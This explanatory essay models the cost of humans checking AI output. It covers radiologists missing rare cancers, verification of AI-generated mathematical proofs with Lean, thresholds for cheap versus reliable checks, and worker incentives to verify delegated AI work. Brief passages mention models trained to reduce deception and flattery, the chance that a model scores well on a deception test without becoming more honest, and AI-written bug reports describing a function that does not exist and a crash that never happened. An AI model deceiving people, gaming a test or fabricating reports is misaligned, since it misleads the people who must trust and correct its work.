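If rarity mainly makes people more cautious about flagging cancer, they miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, and whether that is bad depends on what each error costs. At Ahsen's lower prices, a percentage point of detection is worth about $9.60 per mammogram, and a percentage point of false alarms costs about $12.20. At the rates in Evans's study, reading as cautiously as the clinic did loses $172 per mammogram in missed cancers and saves $86 in follow-up. If follow-up costs $2,612, however, the saving rises to about $183, which makes the cautious reading slightly cheaper. A hospital would therefore need to know its own costs before trying to make its radiologists less cautious.

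### When detection falls with the error rate

The linear model treats d as a constant. But if people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, d falls as p falls, even if they try just as hard. The cost of inspection is then no longer linear in the error rate.

Suppose the invoice clerk's detection rate follows Wolfe's results. Inspection still takes two minutes and repairing an error takes ten, but the invoices are large, so a missed error wastes 100 hours.

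| Error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors per 10,000 invoices | Expected cost if d stays at 93% | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 350 | 216.7 | 216.7 |
| 10% | 84% | 160 | 44.9 | 98.8 |
| 1% | 70% | 30 | 6.3 | 20.1 |

*Costs in minutes per invoice.*

A better model still helps, but less than the firm expects. When the error rate falls from 50% to 1%, the number of errors falls by a factor of 50, but the number of missed errors falls by a factor of only about 12. A firm that tested its clerk on a batch full of mistakes would budget 6.3 minutes per invoice for the best model, when the true cost is more than three times that. The gap depends on E, the loss per missed error. With the original loss of one hour, the actual cost at a 1% error rate would be 2.25 minutes instead of the expected 2.14, a difference that hardly matters.

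The number of missed errors could rise as a model improves, if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Wolfe's figures don't show this, but results from a baggage-screening game might. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If these rates held at exactly 1% and 0.15%, 10,000 bags would contain 100 of a common item, of which players would miss eight, and 15 of a rare one, of which they would miss 11. The comparison is between different items, so it doesn't prove that making one kind of error rarer would have this effect, but an AI model's rarest kinds of mistake may still be the ones that reviewers miss most often.

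The error rate at which checking starts to pay for itself also changes. It is 4.3% with d fixed at 93% and the original invoice costs, but about 5% if d instead declines smoothly between Wolfe's measured points. More importantly, sorting items before inspection gains a second advantage. Removing the safest items saves the time needed to check them and also makes errors more common among the rest, so the person may catch a larger share of those errors.

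### Wrong advice from the AI

Detection can fall further when the inspector sees the AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

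| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a detection rate, since a reader who gave the right rating had overruled a wrong suggestion. At the original invoice costs, inspection isn't worthwhile at any error rate if the detection rate is below 24%, and the inexperienced readers fell below that. At the rates in the table, they would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, while accepting every suggestion would have got 70% right. Only the very experienced readers would have done better than the suggestions, and only slightly. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, though, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to similar care.

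*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a controlled study of people interpreting X-rays, found a smaller effect. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. If all mistakes cost the same, the feedback would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Most medical AI is right far more often than that. But its errors may occur in the cases where mistakes cost the most, so a hospital should weight lost detections by the cost of a missed disease rather than count wrong answers.

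Rarity and over-reliance can reinforce each other. Kunar describes an earlier experiment by Drew and colleagues in which a wrong computer cue did more harm when targets were rare. In Kunar's earlier work, people missed many more cancers when the computer marked the wrong place or marked nothing. A very accurate AI is therefore hard to check, because its mistakes are rare and easy to miss among advice that is usually good.

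### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have people judge the image before they see the computer's marks. Kunar trained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared only after their first search than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. When the marks were optional, people looked at them in only 34% of trials, so viewing them after the first search has to be compulsory to have much effect.

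US rules for older mammography software already required radiologists to read the image alone first. The second look takes extra time. If that adds a tenth to the $167 cost of a reading, it breaks even when detection rises by about 1.7 percentage points. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, however, people searched less of the image on the first reading if they knew that the computer would mark it later. Kunar's volunteers were students, so the size of the benefit for radiologists is uncertain.

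### Second readers

In most organized European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. At best, a second reader who catches 85.6% of cancers would find the same share of those the first reader missed, raising detection by about 12 percentage points. This gain is worth $118 per mammogram at Ahsen's lower prices, which is less than the $167 cost of the second reading, and $181 at the higher payout, which is slightly more. A second reader is easier to justify if the true cost of a reading is well below $167.

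A second reader helps less if both readers miss the same cancers. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too (cited in Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Kunar cites other experiments in which a second reader reduced misses, so the evidence is mixed.

An AI system can serve as the second reader. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 past cases. Cancer detection was about as good as with two human readers, or better, and the human workload fell by between 30.0% and 44.8%. The share of cases that went to a third reader to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, which offset part of the saving. Because the AI reads independently here, it can't influence the first radiologist, but it could still influence the third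 reader.

### Planted cases

Many countries already require airport software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then immediately tells the screener they were fake. The main purpose is training and monitoring, but the fakes also make rare threats seem more common.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students searching for a T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 real images, a tenth of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the real ones without a significant increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Planted cancers or AI mistakes would therefore have to look like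 the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next mistake will look like.

For mammograms, planting 11 cancers per 100 real cases would raise the apparent cancer rate to about 10%. At $167 per reading, this would cost $18 per real mammogram. If detection then rose from 70% to 84%, as Wolfe's results suggest, the gain would be worth $134 at the lower prices. But people read more slowly when they expect to find something. Becker's students took 8% longer to decide that a target was absent, and the same slowdown in radiologists would raise the cost to about $34. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, where planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, such decisions took 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. If radiologists slowed down that much, the planted cases would cost $146 per mammogram, more than the $134 gain.

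Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases were a better use of time than a second reader by comparing two versions with the same workload. In one, two people searched each real image. In the other, only one person did, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a planted target. With planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

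Planted cases are still useful for measuring d, which a hospital can't learn from its ordinary records because nobody knows until later which cancers were missed. Evans and colleagues propose making them part of routine audits. The cases have to be rare enough not to change how people read, so measurement is slow. Over nine months, readers missed 30% of 50 planted cancers, but the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 18% to 45%.

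### Making cancers more common in the pile

Delegating the low-risk cases to an AI system also makes cancers more common among the cases that remain, without adding fictitious patients. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports on a prospective trial with 31,301 women in which this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, yet the cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%.

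Ahsen's model can't produce this result. In that model, the AI only reduces the number of women whose scans the radiologist reads, and the radiologist reads the remaining scans no better than before. Delegation can therefore never find more cancers than a radiologist reading every scan. In the trial, the AI also advised radiologists on the scans they read, which probably explains part of the gain. The rest may have come from radiologists finding cancer more often and becoming readier to report it, which would increase both detection and recalls. The published summaries don't separate the two explanations.

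Because detection and recalls rose by about the same proportion, each extra cancer found required roughly as many recalls as each cancer radiologists were already finding. At the recall rate in Ahsen's data, that is about 88 recalls, or $108,000 of follow-up at the lower price. The change would be worth making if a missed cancer cost more than that, even before counting the readings it saved.

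## Mathematics: automatic checks before human ones

Mathematicians who check AI-generated proofs go through many failures for each success, just as radiologists in breast screening recall dozens of healthy women for each cancer they find. But a computer can do some of the mathematicians' checking for them.

A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, both solved and unsolved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) counted the failures as well as the successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They point out that claims about AI speeding up mathematics often leave out the time people spend on wrong answers.

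### From 700 problems to 13 useful answers

Aletheia includes a verifier that checks each draft proof, written in ordinary mathematical language, for mistakes. It passed 212 answers. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
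| Answers that people could firmly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Answered the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other 137 graded answers were fundamentally flawed. Fifty more were valid proofs of statements Erdős had not intended, often trivial ones. Most of these misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site specifies which meaning applies, but nobody had given Aletheia those definitions. Adding them to the prompt would have taken a little one-off work and might have saved people from reading dozens of useless proofs.

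Nine of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and rediscovered the other four by itself. The experts thought that none of the four new answers would merit a research paper on its own. At one point they had believed that nine answers were new, but the number fell as they searched the literature further. Searching the literature and working out what each problem really meant took longer than any other step.

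### Cost per useful result

If inspecting a candidate costs V and a share u of the candidates are useful, people inspect 1/u candidates for each useful one, so a useful result costs

V/u.

This is the same calculation as the cost of finding one more relevant document in a lawsuit. For the 200 graded answers, the result depends heavily on what counts as useful.

| What counts as useful | Share of candidates | Cost per useful result |
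|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 31.5% | 3.2V |
| Answers the intended question | 6.5% | 15.4V |
| Apparently new | 2% | 50V |

If checking each candidate takes an hour, finding an answer to the intended question takes about 15 hours of checking, and finding a new one takes 50. Counting every correct proof as a success would reduce the figure to about three hours.

Even the middle row mixes results of different value, since pointing to an old paper is worth less than proving something new. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. It adds that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

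As with the GDPval tasks, checking the AI's attempts beats solving a problem by hand only if V is less than u times S. Here u is 6.5%, so if a specialist would need 16 hours to settle a problem, the checks have to average about an hour or less. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have settled almost all of these problems, so S may not have been very large. But few such experts are available, and nobody had asked them.

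The AI verifier saved people from grading 488 of the 700 answers. Grading all 700 would have cost up to 54V per useful result. The true saving is uncertain because some of the 488 ungraded answers may have been useful.

The quick human check saved time too. If it took half an hour per answer and a specialist's check took eight hours, quickly checking all 212 answers and sending 27 to specialists would take 322 hours, or about 25 hours per useful result. Sending all 212 to specialists would take about 130 hours per useful result. The quick check may also have discarded some good answers, and Feng and colleagues accept that it made the judgements noisier.

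Accepted answers seem to cost far less when the problems are better posed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia also tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers. Even if the assessors had to read an answer to all ten problems, each accepted answer would have cost only 10V/6, or about 1.7V.

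### What a machine-checked proof saves

Experts don't always agree on whether a proof is correct. Five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's answers, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" for an important step. Four accepted this, but the fifth found it too vague, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rules out this kind of dispute. Every step has to follow from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, and a computer checks that it does, so the author has to spell out steps that a journal article would skip.

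To estimate what Lean could have saved in the Erdős study, let A be the cost of checking a proof's steps and B the cost of checking what it means and whether it is new. If people do the second check only on proofs whose steps are right, 200 candidates cost 200A + 63B, or 15.4A + 4.8B per useful result. If Lean checks the steps, the cost per useful result falls to 4.8B plus the cost of translating the proofs into Lean. Leaving out translation, Lean saves about 61% of the human cost if B is twice A, and about 24% if B is ten times A.

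Feng and colleagues doubted that Lean could have done this for their problems. Very little of the research literature existed in Lean, so a model working in it would have had few earlier results to build on. Lean also can't check whether a problem statement is the one Erdős intended. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the website stated it. The problem was non-trivial, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had made a mistake when he wrote it down.

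### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A much more important result shows how the human work changes when the proof is in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm for n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so each extra variable would multiply the work by a constant factor. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c above zero, it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

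According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), OpenAI's model found the argument on October 16, and the Lean version was ready the next day. Fortnow accepted that the hypothesis was false without checking the proof himself.

Somebody still had to check that the Lean statement matched the intended theorem. A small change in wording can make a deep theorem trivial. For example, the claim "for every formula, there is a fast program that gives the right answer" is obviously true, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right. The intended claim is that a single fast program works for all formulas. Lean would accept a proof of either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time than in the written paper.

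Szeider also worked out how large an input must be before the algorithm is faster than trying every possibility. For any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm is an exhaustive search, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

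The result matters for theory because hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Fortnow notes that their conclusions have lost their support but could still be true. The algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. A reader could not learn any of this just from seeing that the Lean proof compiles.

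Understanding the argument also takes work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as a form of raw research data. OpenAI asked three theorists, two of whom had helped to propose the hypothesis, to lead a group to examine and explain the proof. The theorists said that their involvement was not a certification and that other people needed to be able to reconstruct the result. Within days, two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen similarly complained that an earlier OpenAI paper buried its main ideas deep in the text. The paper came with a Lean proof, but Yuen wrote that this "doesn't give me any understanding".

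### What the automatic check costs

The savings can still be large. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation into Lean has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. If a formal statement takes an hour and a page takes half an hour, that is 12 hours instead of about 125. At $100 an hour, the reading costs $1,200 instead of about $12,500. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, or about a sixth of what reading the proofs would have cost without Lean.

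Translating a proof into Lean can take a long time. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why even some short proofs are laborious to translate. One of its examples relies on the fact that a computer can combine a few simple operations quickly. Fortnow had left this out when presenting the proof because it is so obvious, but showing it in Lean means working through the details of an idealized computer. Such difficulties may not last, since OpenAI released a Lean proof of the kind of theorem Fortnow had thought too awkward to prove in Lean before the post even went up, and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

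An automatic check is most valuable when most attempts fail. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) says these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its AI. If people had read one attempt at each problem, the checking would have cost more than 10V per solved problem. Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs at first, so people still had a lot to check.

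### A cheap check, then a reliable one

Lean almost never accepts a proof with a gap, but it can't pass a valid proof that nobody has managed to translate into its language. Most cheap checks, including Aletheia's verifier, accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* works out when to rely on such a check and when to pay for a reliable one.

The cheap check gives each answer a score, q, which is the probability that the answer is right. Let the reliable check cost 1, and measure the other costs in the same unit. If accepting a wrong answer costs a and rejecting a right one costs b, the expected costs are:

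| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | a(1 − q) |
| Reject | bq |
| Use the reliable check | 1 |

Rejecting an answer costs less than checking it when q is below 1/b, and accepting it costs less when q is above 1 − 1/a. Between these thresholds, the reliable check is worth its cost. With a = 10 and b = 4, the system rejects answers that score below 25%, accepts those above 90%, and sends the rest to the reliable check. If errors cost so little that 1/a + 1/b is more than one, there is no middle zone and the reliable check is never worthwhile.

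The lower threshold restates the cost per useful result. If a useful answer is worth b checks, a candidate is worth inspecting only when its chance of being useful is above 1/b. At the Erdős study's 6.5%, inspection is worthwhile only if a useful answer is worth at least 15.4 checks.

These thresholds depend on the scores being accurate probabilities, so the paper also describes an algorithm that works when they aren't. The user sets one limit on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, and another on the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. Whenever the reliable check shows whether an answer is right, the algorithm adjusts its thresholds to stay within these limits. It also sends a small random sample of the high- and low-scoring answers to the reliable check, because otherwise it could keep accepting high-scoring wrong answers without the errors being detected.

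With high probability, the algorithm keeps to the limits to within a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. This holds even if the questions change over time or the automatic check is poor. But the margin can be wide. If the algorithm samples 10% of the high- and low-scoring answers and adjusts its thresholds in steps of 0.05, the paper's formula gives a margin, at 95% confidence, of about ten percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers and three after 100,000. The algorithm did better in tests, where error rates settled near their 15% targets.

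The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Among 100 candidates like those in the Erdős study, 93.5 are not useful. A system that accepts 5% of these useless candidates lets through 4.7, alongside at most 6.5 useful ones. About two in five of its accepted answers could then be useless, even though it has kept to its limit.

### How many checks it saved

The researchers tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. One wrong digit usually ruins a puzzle. The last column of the next table shows the number of extra reliable checks per extra puzzle solved, compared with the row above.

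| Policy | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle | Checks per extra puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 | – |
| Error limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 23 |
| Error limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 26 |
| Error limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 81 |
| Reliable check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 | 223 |

With limits of 1%, the system solved almost as many puzzles as it did with every digit checked, using 46% fewer reliable checks. But the last column suggests that even a 1% limit is often too strict. If a solved puzzle is worth 50 checks, limits of 5% are best, and checking every digit is worthwhile only if a solved puzzle is worth more than 223 checks. The last two steps each add only about one percentage point, so their ratios are imprecise.

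The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in the MATH set, where the automatic check was less often conclusive. The system solved 60% of them with two reliable checks per problem, while checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. Each extra problem solved therefore took about 23 more checks, a tenth as many as each of the last few Sudoku puzzles. It makes sense to check more thoroughly when the automatic check can't separate good answers from bad ones.

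The thresholds depend only on the score, not on the type of question, so a system could meet its limits on average while accepting far too many wrong answers in geometry. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving the system several cheap checks with different costs, each with its own pair of thresholds. The system learns which checks to use from their past performance. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, this method cost less and was more accurate than relying on either of two cheap checks alone.

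### When there is nothing to check against

All of these methods need a reliable check. For many research decisions, such as which project to start, the best available check is an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could stand in for experts in choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before these discussions and 68% for the revised scores they were strongly confident in. The final test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. That figure therefore describes fairly clear-cut choices, and people would presumably agree less often on a typical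 pair.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Suppose the experts' choices are right, and choosing the worse proposal wastes E. Following the model then wastes 0.40E on average, while asking a person takes V to compare the proposals and still wastes 0.23E on average. Asking is worthwhile if V is less than 0.17E. If the comparison takes an hour, asking is worthwhile when a bad choice wastes more than about six hours, and a poor research project can waste months.

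A model this weak is not much use as a first filter either. In a simple example, one proposal in ten is good, and the scores of good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width. If a judge that prefers the good proposal in 60% of good-bad pairs discarded the lower-scoring half of all proposals, people would read eight proposals for each good one instead of ten, but more than a third of the good ones would be lost. If the judge were right about 77% of the pairs, the same cut would reduce the reading to six proposals for each good one and lose about a sixth of the good ones.

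These calculations treat agreement with experts as accuracy, but nobody carried out the projects to see which were better. A model could disagree with the experts and be right. The 77% figure has the same weakness, because it measures how often researchers agree with one another.

Models can be more useful in safety research when a test can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and used public benchmarks to score each attempt. The agents worked on ten faults, and their best methods reduced them significantly. A benchmark can do some of what Lean does for proofs, by rejecting most failures before a person looks at them. But a person still has to decide whether a model that scores better on a test of deception has become more honest.

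## Who pays for checking, and who pays for errors

The linear model adds the cost of checking to the cost of missed errors as if one person bore both, but often different people bear them. Checking an invoice takes a clerk two minutes, but if the clerk skips the check and a wrong payment goes out, the firm loses an hour. Unless the firm traces the mistake to the clerk, the clerk's easiest policy is to accept everything, however often the AI is wrong.

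*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, analyses this conflict. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI model and how hard to check the result. The employer judges the worker by results and doesn't control either decision. The worker and employer both gain if the task succeeds and lose if it fails, but the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

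### The worker's choice

The detection rate, d, depends on how much effort, e, the worker puts into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main example uses the curve

d(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe),

where α is the worker's checking ability. Returns diminish as effort grows. A worker with an ability of 1 catches a third of the errors with an effort of 0.25, half with 0.5, and two-thirds with the maximum effort of 1.

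Let g be the probability that the worker delegates the task, and h the worker's own error rate. The task succeeds with probability

(1 − g)(1 − h) + g[1 − p + p·d(e)(1 − h)].

The first term covers tasks done by hand. The second covers correct AI outputs, plus wrong ones that the worker catches and then redoes successfully. The worker's expected cost is

(1 − g)S + g[M + V(e) + p·d(e)S].

In the default example, one unit is the cost of checking an output with maximum effort. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's cost. The AI is right 65% of the time and costs nothing to run, while the worker is right 75% of the time. Solving by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's execution efficiency, so at an efficiency of 0.5 it costs 2.5.

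| Policy at efficiency 0.5 | Success rate | Worker's cost | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, no checking | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check, ability 0.3 | 71% | 0.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Delegate and check, ability 1 | 80% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

*The last two rows use the effort that is best for the worker.*

Unchecked delegation saves the worker 2.5 units of effort but makes failure ten percentage points more likely. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, so the added risk lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. It lowers the employer's by 2.6, while the saved effort is worth only 0.75 to the employer. Switching from hand work to unchecked delegation therefore leaves the worker 1.1 better off and the employer 1.85 worse off.

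A worker with a checking ability of 1 chooses an effort of 0.68 and catches 58% of the AI's errors. Both the worker and the employer are then better off than if the work were done by hand. Below an ability of about 0.18, the worker doesn't check at all, because even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth to the worker. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, but too little to make up for the AI's lower accuracy, so the employer would still be better off without the AI.

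### Why behaviour changes abruptly

For any given checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in g, so the worker delegates everything or nothing, just as a firm should inspect all of a uniform batch or none of it. A tiny change in the worker's ability or the AI's quality can therefore turn a small loss from delegation into a small gain and move the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

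In the example above, every worker with an efficiency of 0.5 delegates, and checking effort rises smoothly from zero as ability passes 0.18. Effort jumps only at efficiencies above 0.72, where a worker would rather do the work by hand than delegate it unchecked.

At an efficiency of 0.75, for instance, a worker whose checking ability is below 0.25 ignores the AI. Just above 0.25, the worker delegates every task and checks with an effort of 0.55. The worker is almost indifferent between the two policies, but the switch lowers the success rate from 75% to 71% and the employer's utility from 7.1 to 6.2. The employer's utility doesn't return to 7.1 until the worker's ability reaches about 0.38. Training that raised checking ability from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore make this worker less valuable to the employer.

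### What the employer can change

Buying a better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a worker with an efficiency of 0.75 can't check the AI's output. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand. If the employer installs one that is right 70% of the time, the worker delegates, the success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 0.9. This worker would delegate to any AI with an accuracy between about 66% and 74%, even though the employer would be better off if the worker did the task by hand.

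The employer could also pay a bonus for success. Huang and colleagues test a transfer of one unit per success and find that it helps with some workers and hurts with others. For the worker with an ability of 1 in the table, it raises the success rate only from 80.2% to 80.6% and leaves the employer 0.7 worse off, because the employer mostly pays for successes that would have happened anyway. The bonus is worthwhile mainly when it changes a worker's policy. For example, at an efficiency of 0.71, it makes a worker who can't check go back to working by hand, and the employer gains 1.4. A second version lets the employer choose the best bonus for each worker, but part of the resulting gain comes from an added assumption that the bonus improves motivation, with a benefit that grows with the square of the bonus.

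An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would raise the effort of the worker with an ability of 0.3 from 0.49 to 0.75. The employer's utility would rise from 6.3 to 6.6, still slightly below its level when the work is done by hand. For a worker with an ability of 1, a lump sum of 0.1 for maximum effort would work better than a reward per unit. The worker gives up only 0.07 by checking that hard, and the employer gains almost 0.5 before paying the bonus. But time spent with a document open isn't the same as careful checking, so a worker paid for effort can fake it.

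The remaining option is to train the worker. If raising either ability by the same amount costs the same, improving checking is usually the cheaper way to meet the employer's standard. That comparison depends on the scales chosen for the two abilities, since nobody knows what it would cost to train a worker to score a tenth of a point higher on either one.

### How much depends on a rational worker

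In this model, the employer loses even though the worker makes no mistakes in choosing. Workers responding to their own costs is enough to create the basic conflict. Unintended lapses in detection, such as radiologists missing rare cancers, would add to the employer's loss.

The size of the conflict depends more on how the two sides share costs. With the default numbers, the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If it bore the full cost, hand work would be worth 5.0 to the employer and unchecked delegation 4.9, so the loss of 1.85 would shrink to 0.1. A firm that pays by the hour and gets back the time saved is close to this case. The larger loss fits a firm whose salaried workers keep the time they save. Huang and colleagues say they chose the numbers to make such effects visible, so the example doesn't show how common the effects are.

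The exact switching points depend on the worker knowing how accurate the AI is. Suppose the worker with an efficiency of 0.75 who can't check believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 65%. The worker then delegates everything and loses 0.15, while the employer loses 2.2, nearly 15 times as much. Because the worker's own loss is so small, the worker has little reason to measure the AI's accuracy carefully.

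Other extensions make the switches between policies more gradual or change where they occur. If delegating brings an extra cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the boundaries between policies less sharp. Letting workers repair errors for 80% of the cost of a full redo changes little. A tight time limit leads some workers to delegate without checking. With 0.6 units of time per task, only workers with an efficiency of at least 0.88 can still work by hand, and some of the others are too poor at checking for it to be worth their effort. If the first moments of checking find almost no errors, checking effort jumps from zero to a substantial level once ability is high enough, instead of rising smoothly.

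The model also implies that access to AI never leaves workers worse off by their own standards, since they can always ignore it. The software developers in METR's first trial were also free to ignore it, but they took longer with AI and believed that they had saved time. Either they valued something other than time or they chose badly, and in the model workers choose badly only when their beliefs are mistaken.

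Data on radiologists provide an illustration rather than a test. Huang and colleagues took one clinician from Collab-CXR, an experiment in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the success rate was 44.7% for the clinician alone, 36.8% for the AI alone, and 39.5% for the clinician with the AI. The last two figures differ by one case, and the estimate that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors depends entirely on that case.

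Two further choices favour the model. It assumes that people never overrule a correct AI output, so the researchers removed the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, which the researchers attribute partly to the time needed to enter answers. After they subtracted an estimate of that time, the cost with AI was 116.8 seconds instead of 172.5.

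They then assumed that the clinician had put the optimal amount of effort into checking, and used this to estimate how much a correct reading was worth to the clinician. By this estimate, the clinician should have ignored the AI and worked alone. Because the calculation assumes the clinician was rational, the data can't show whether that was true. To test it, researchers could let clinicians choose whether to use the AI and see whether they switch where the model predicts.

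### When the sender doesn't pay for checking

The worker in this model has something to lose from a failure. Someone who sends AI-written work to strangers may have almost nothing to lose, and so little reason to check it. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have dealt with this problem in reports of security flaws.

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, or about $1,100 each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. But only about 5% of the reports received in 2025 had proved genuine, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop. His slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one example, which reported a fault in a nonexistent function and a crash that had not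 happened.

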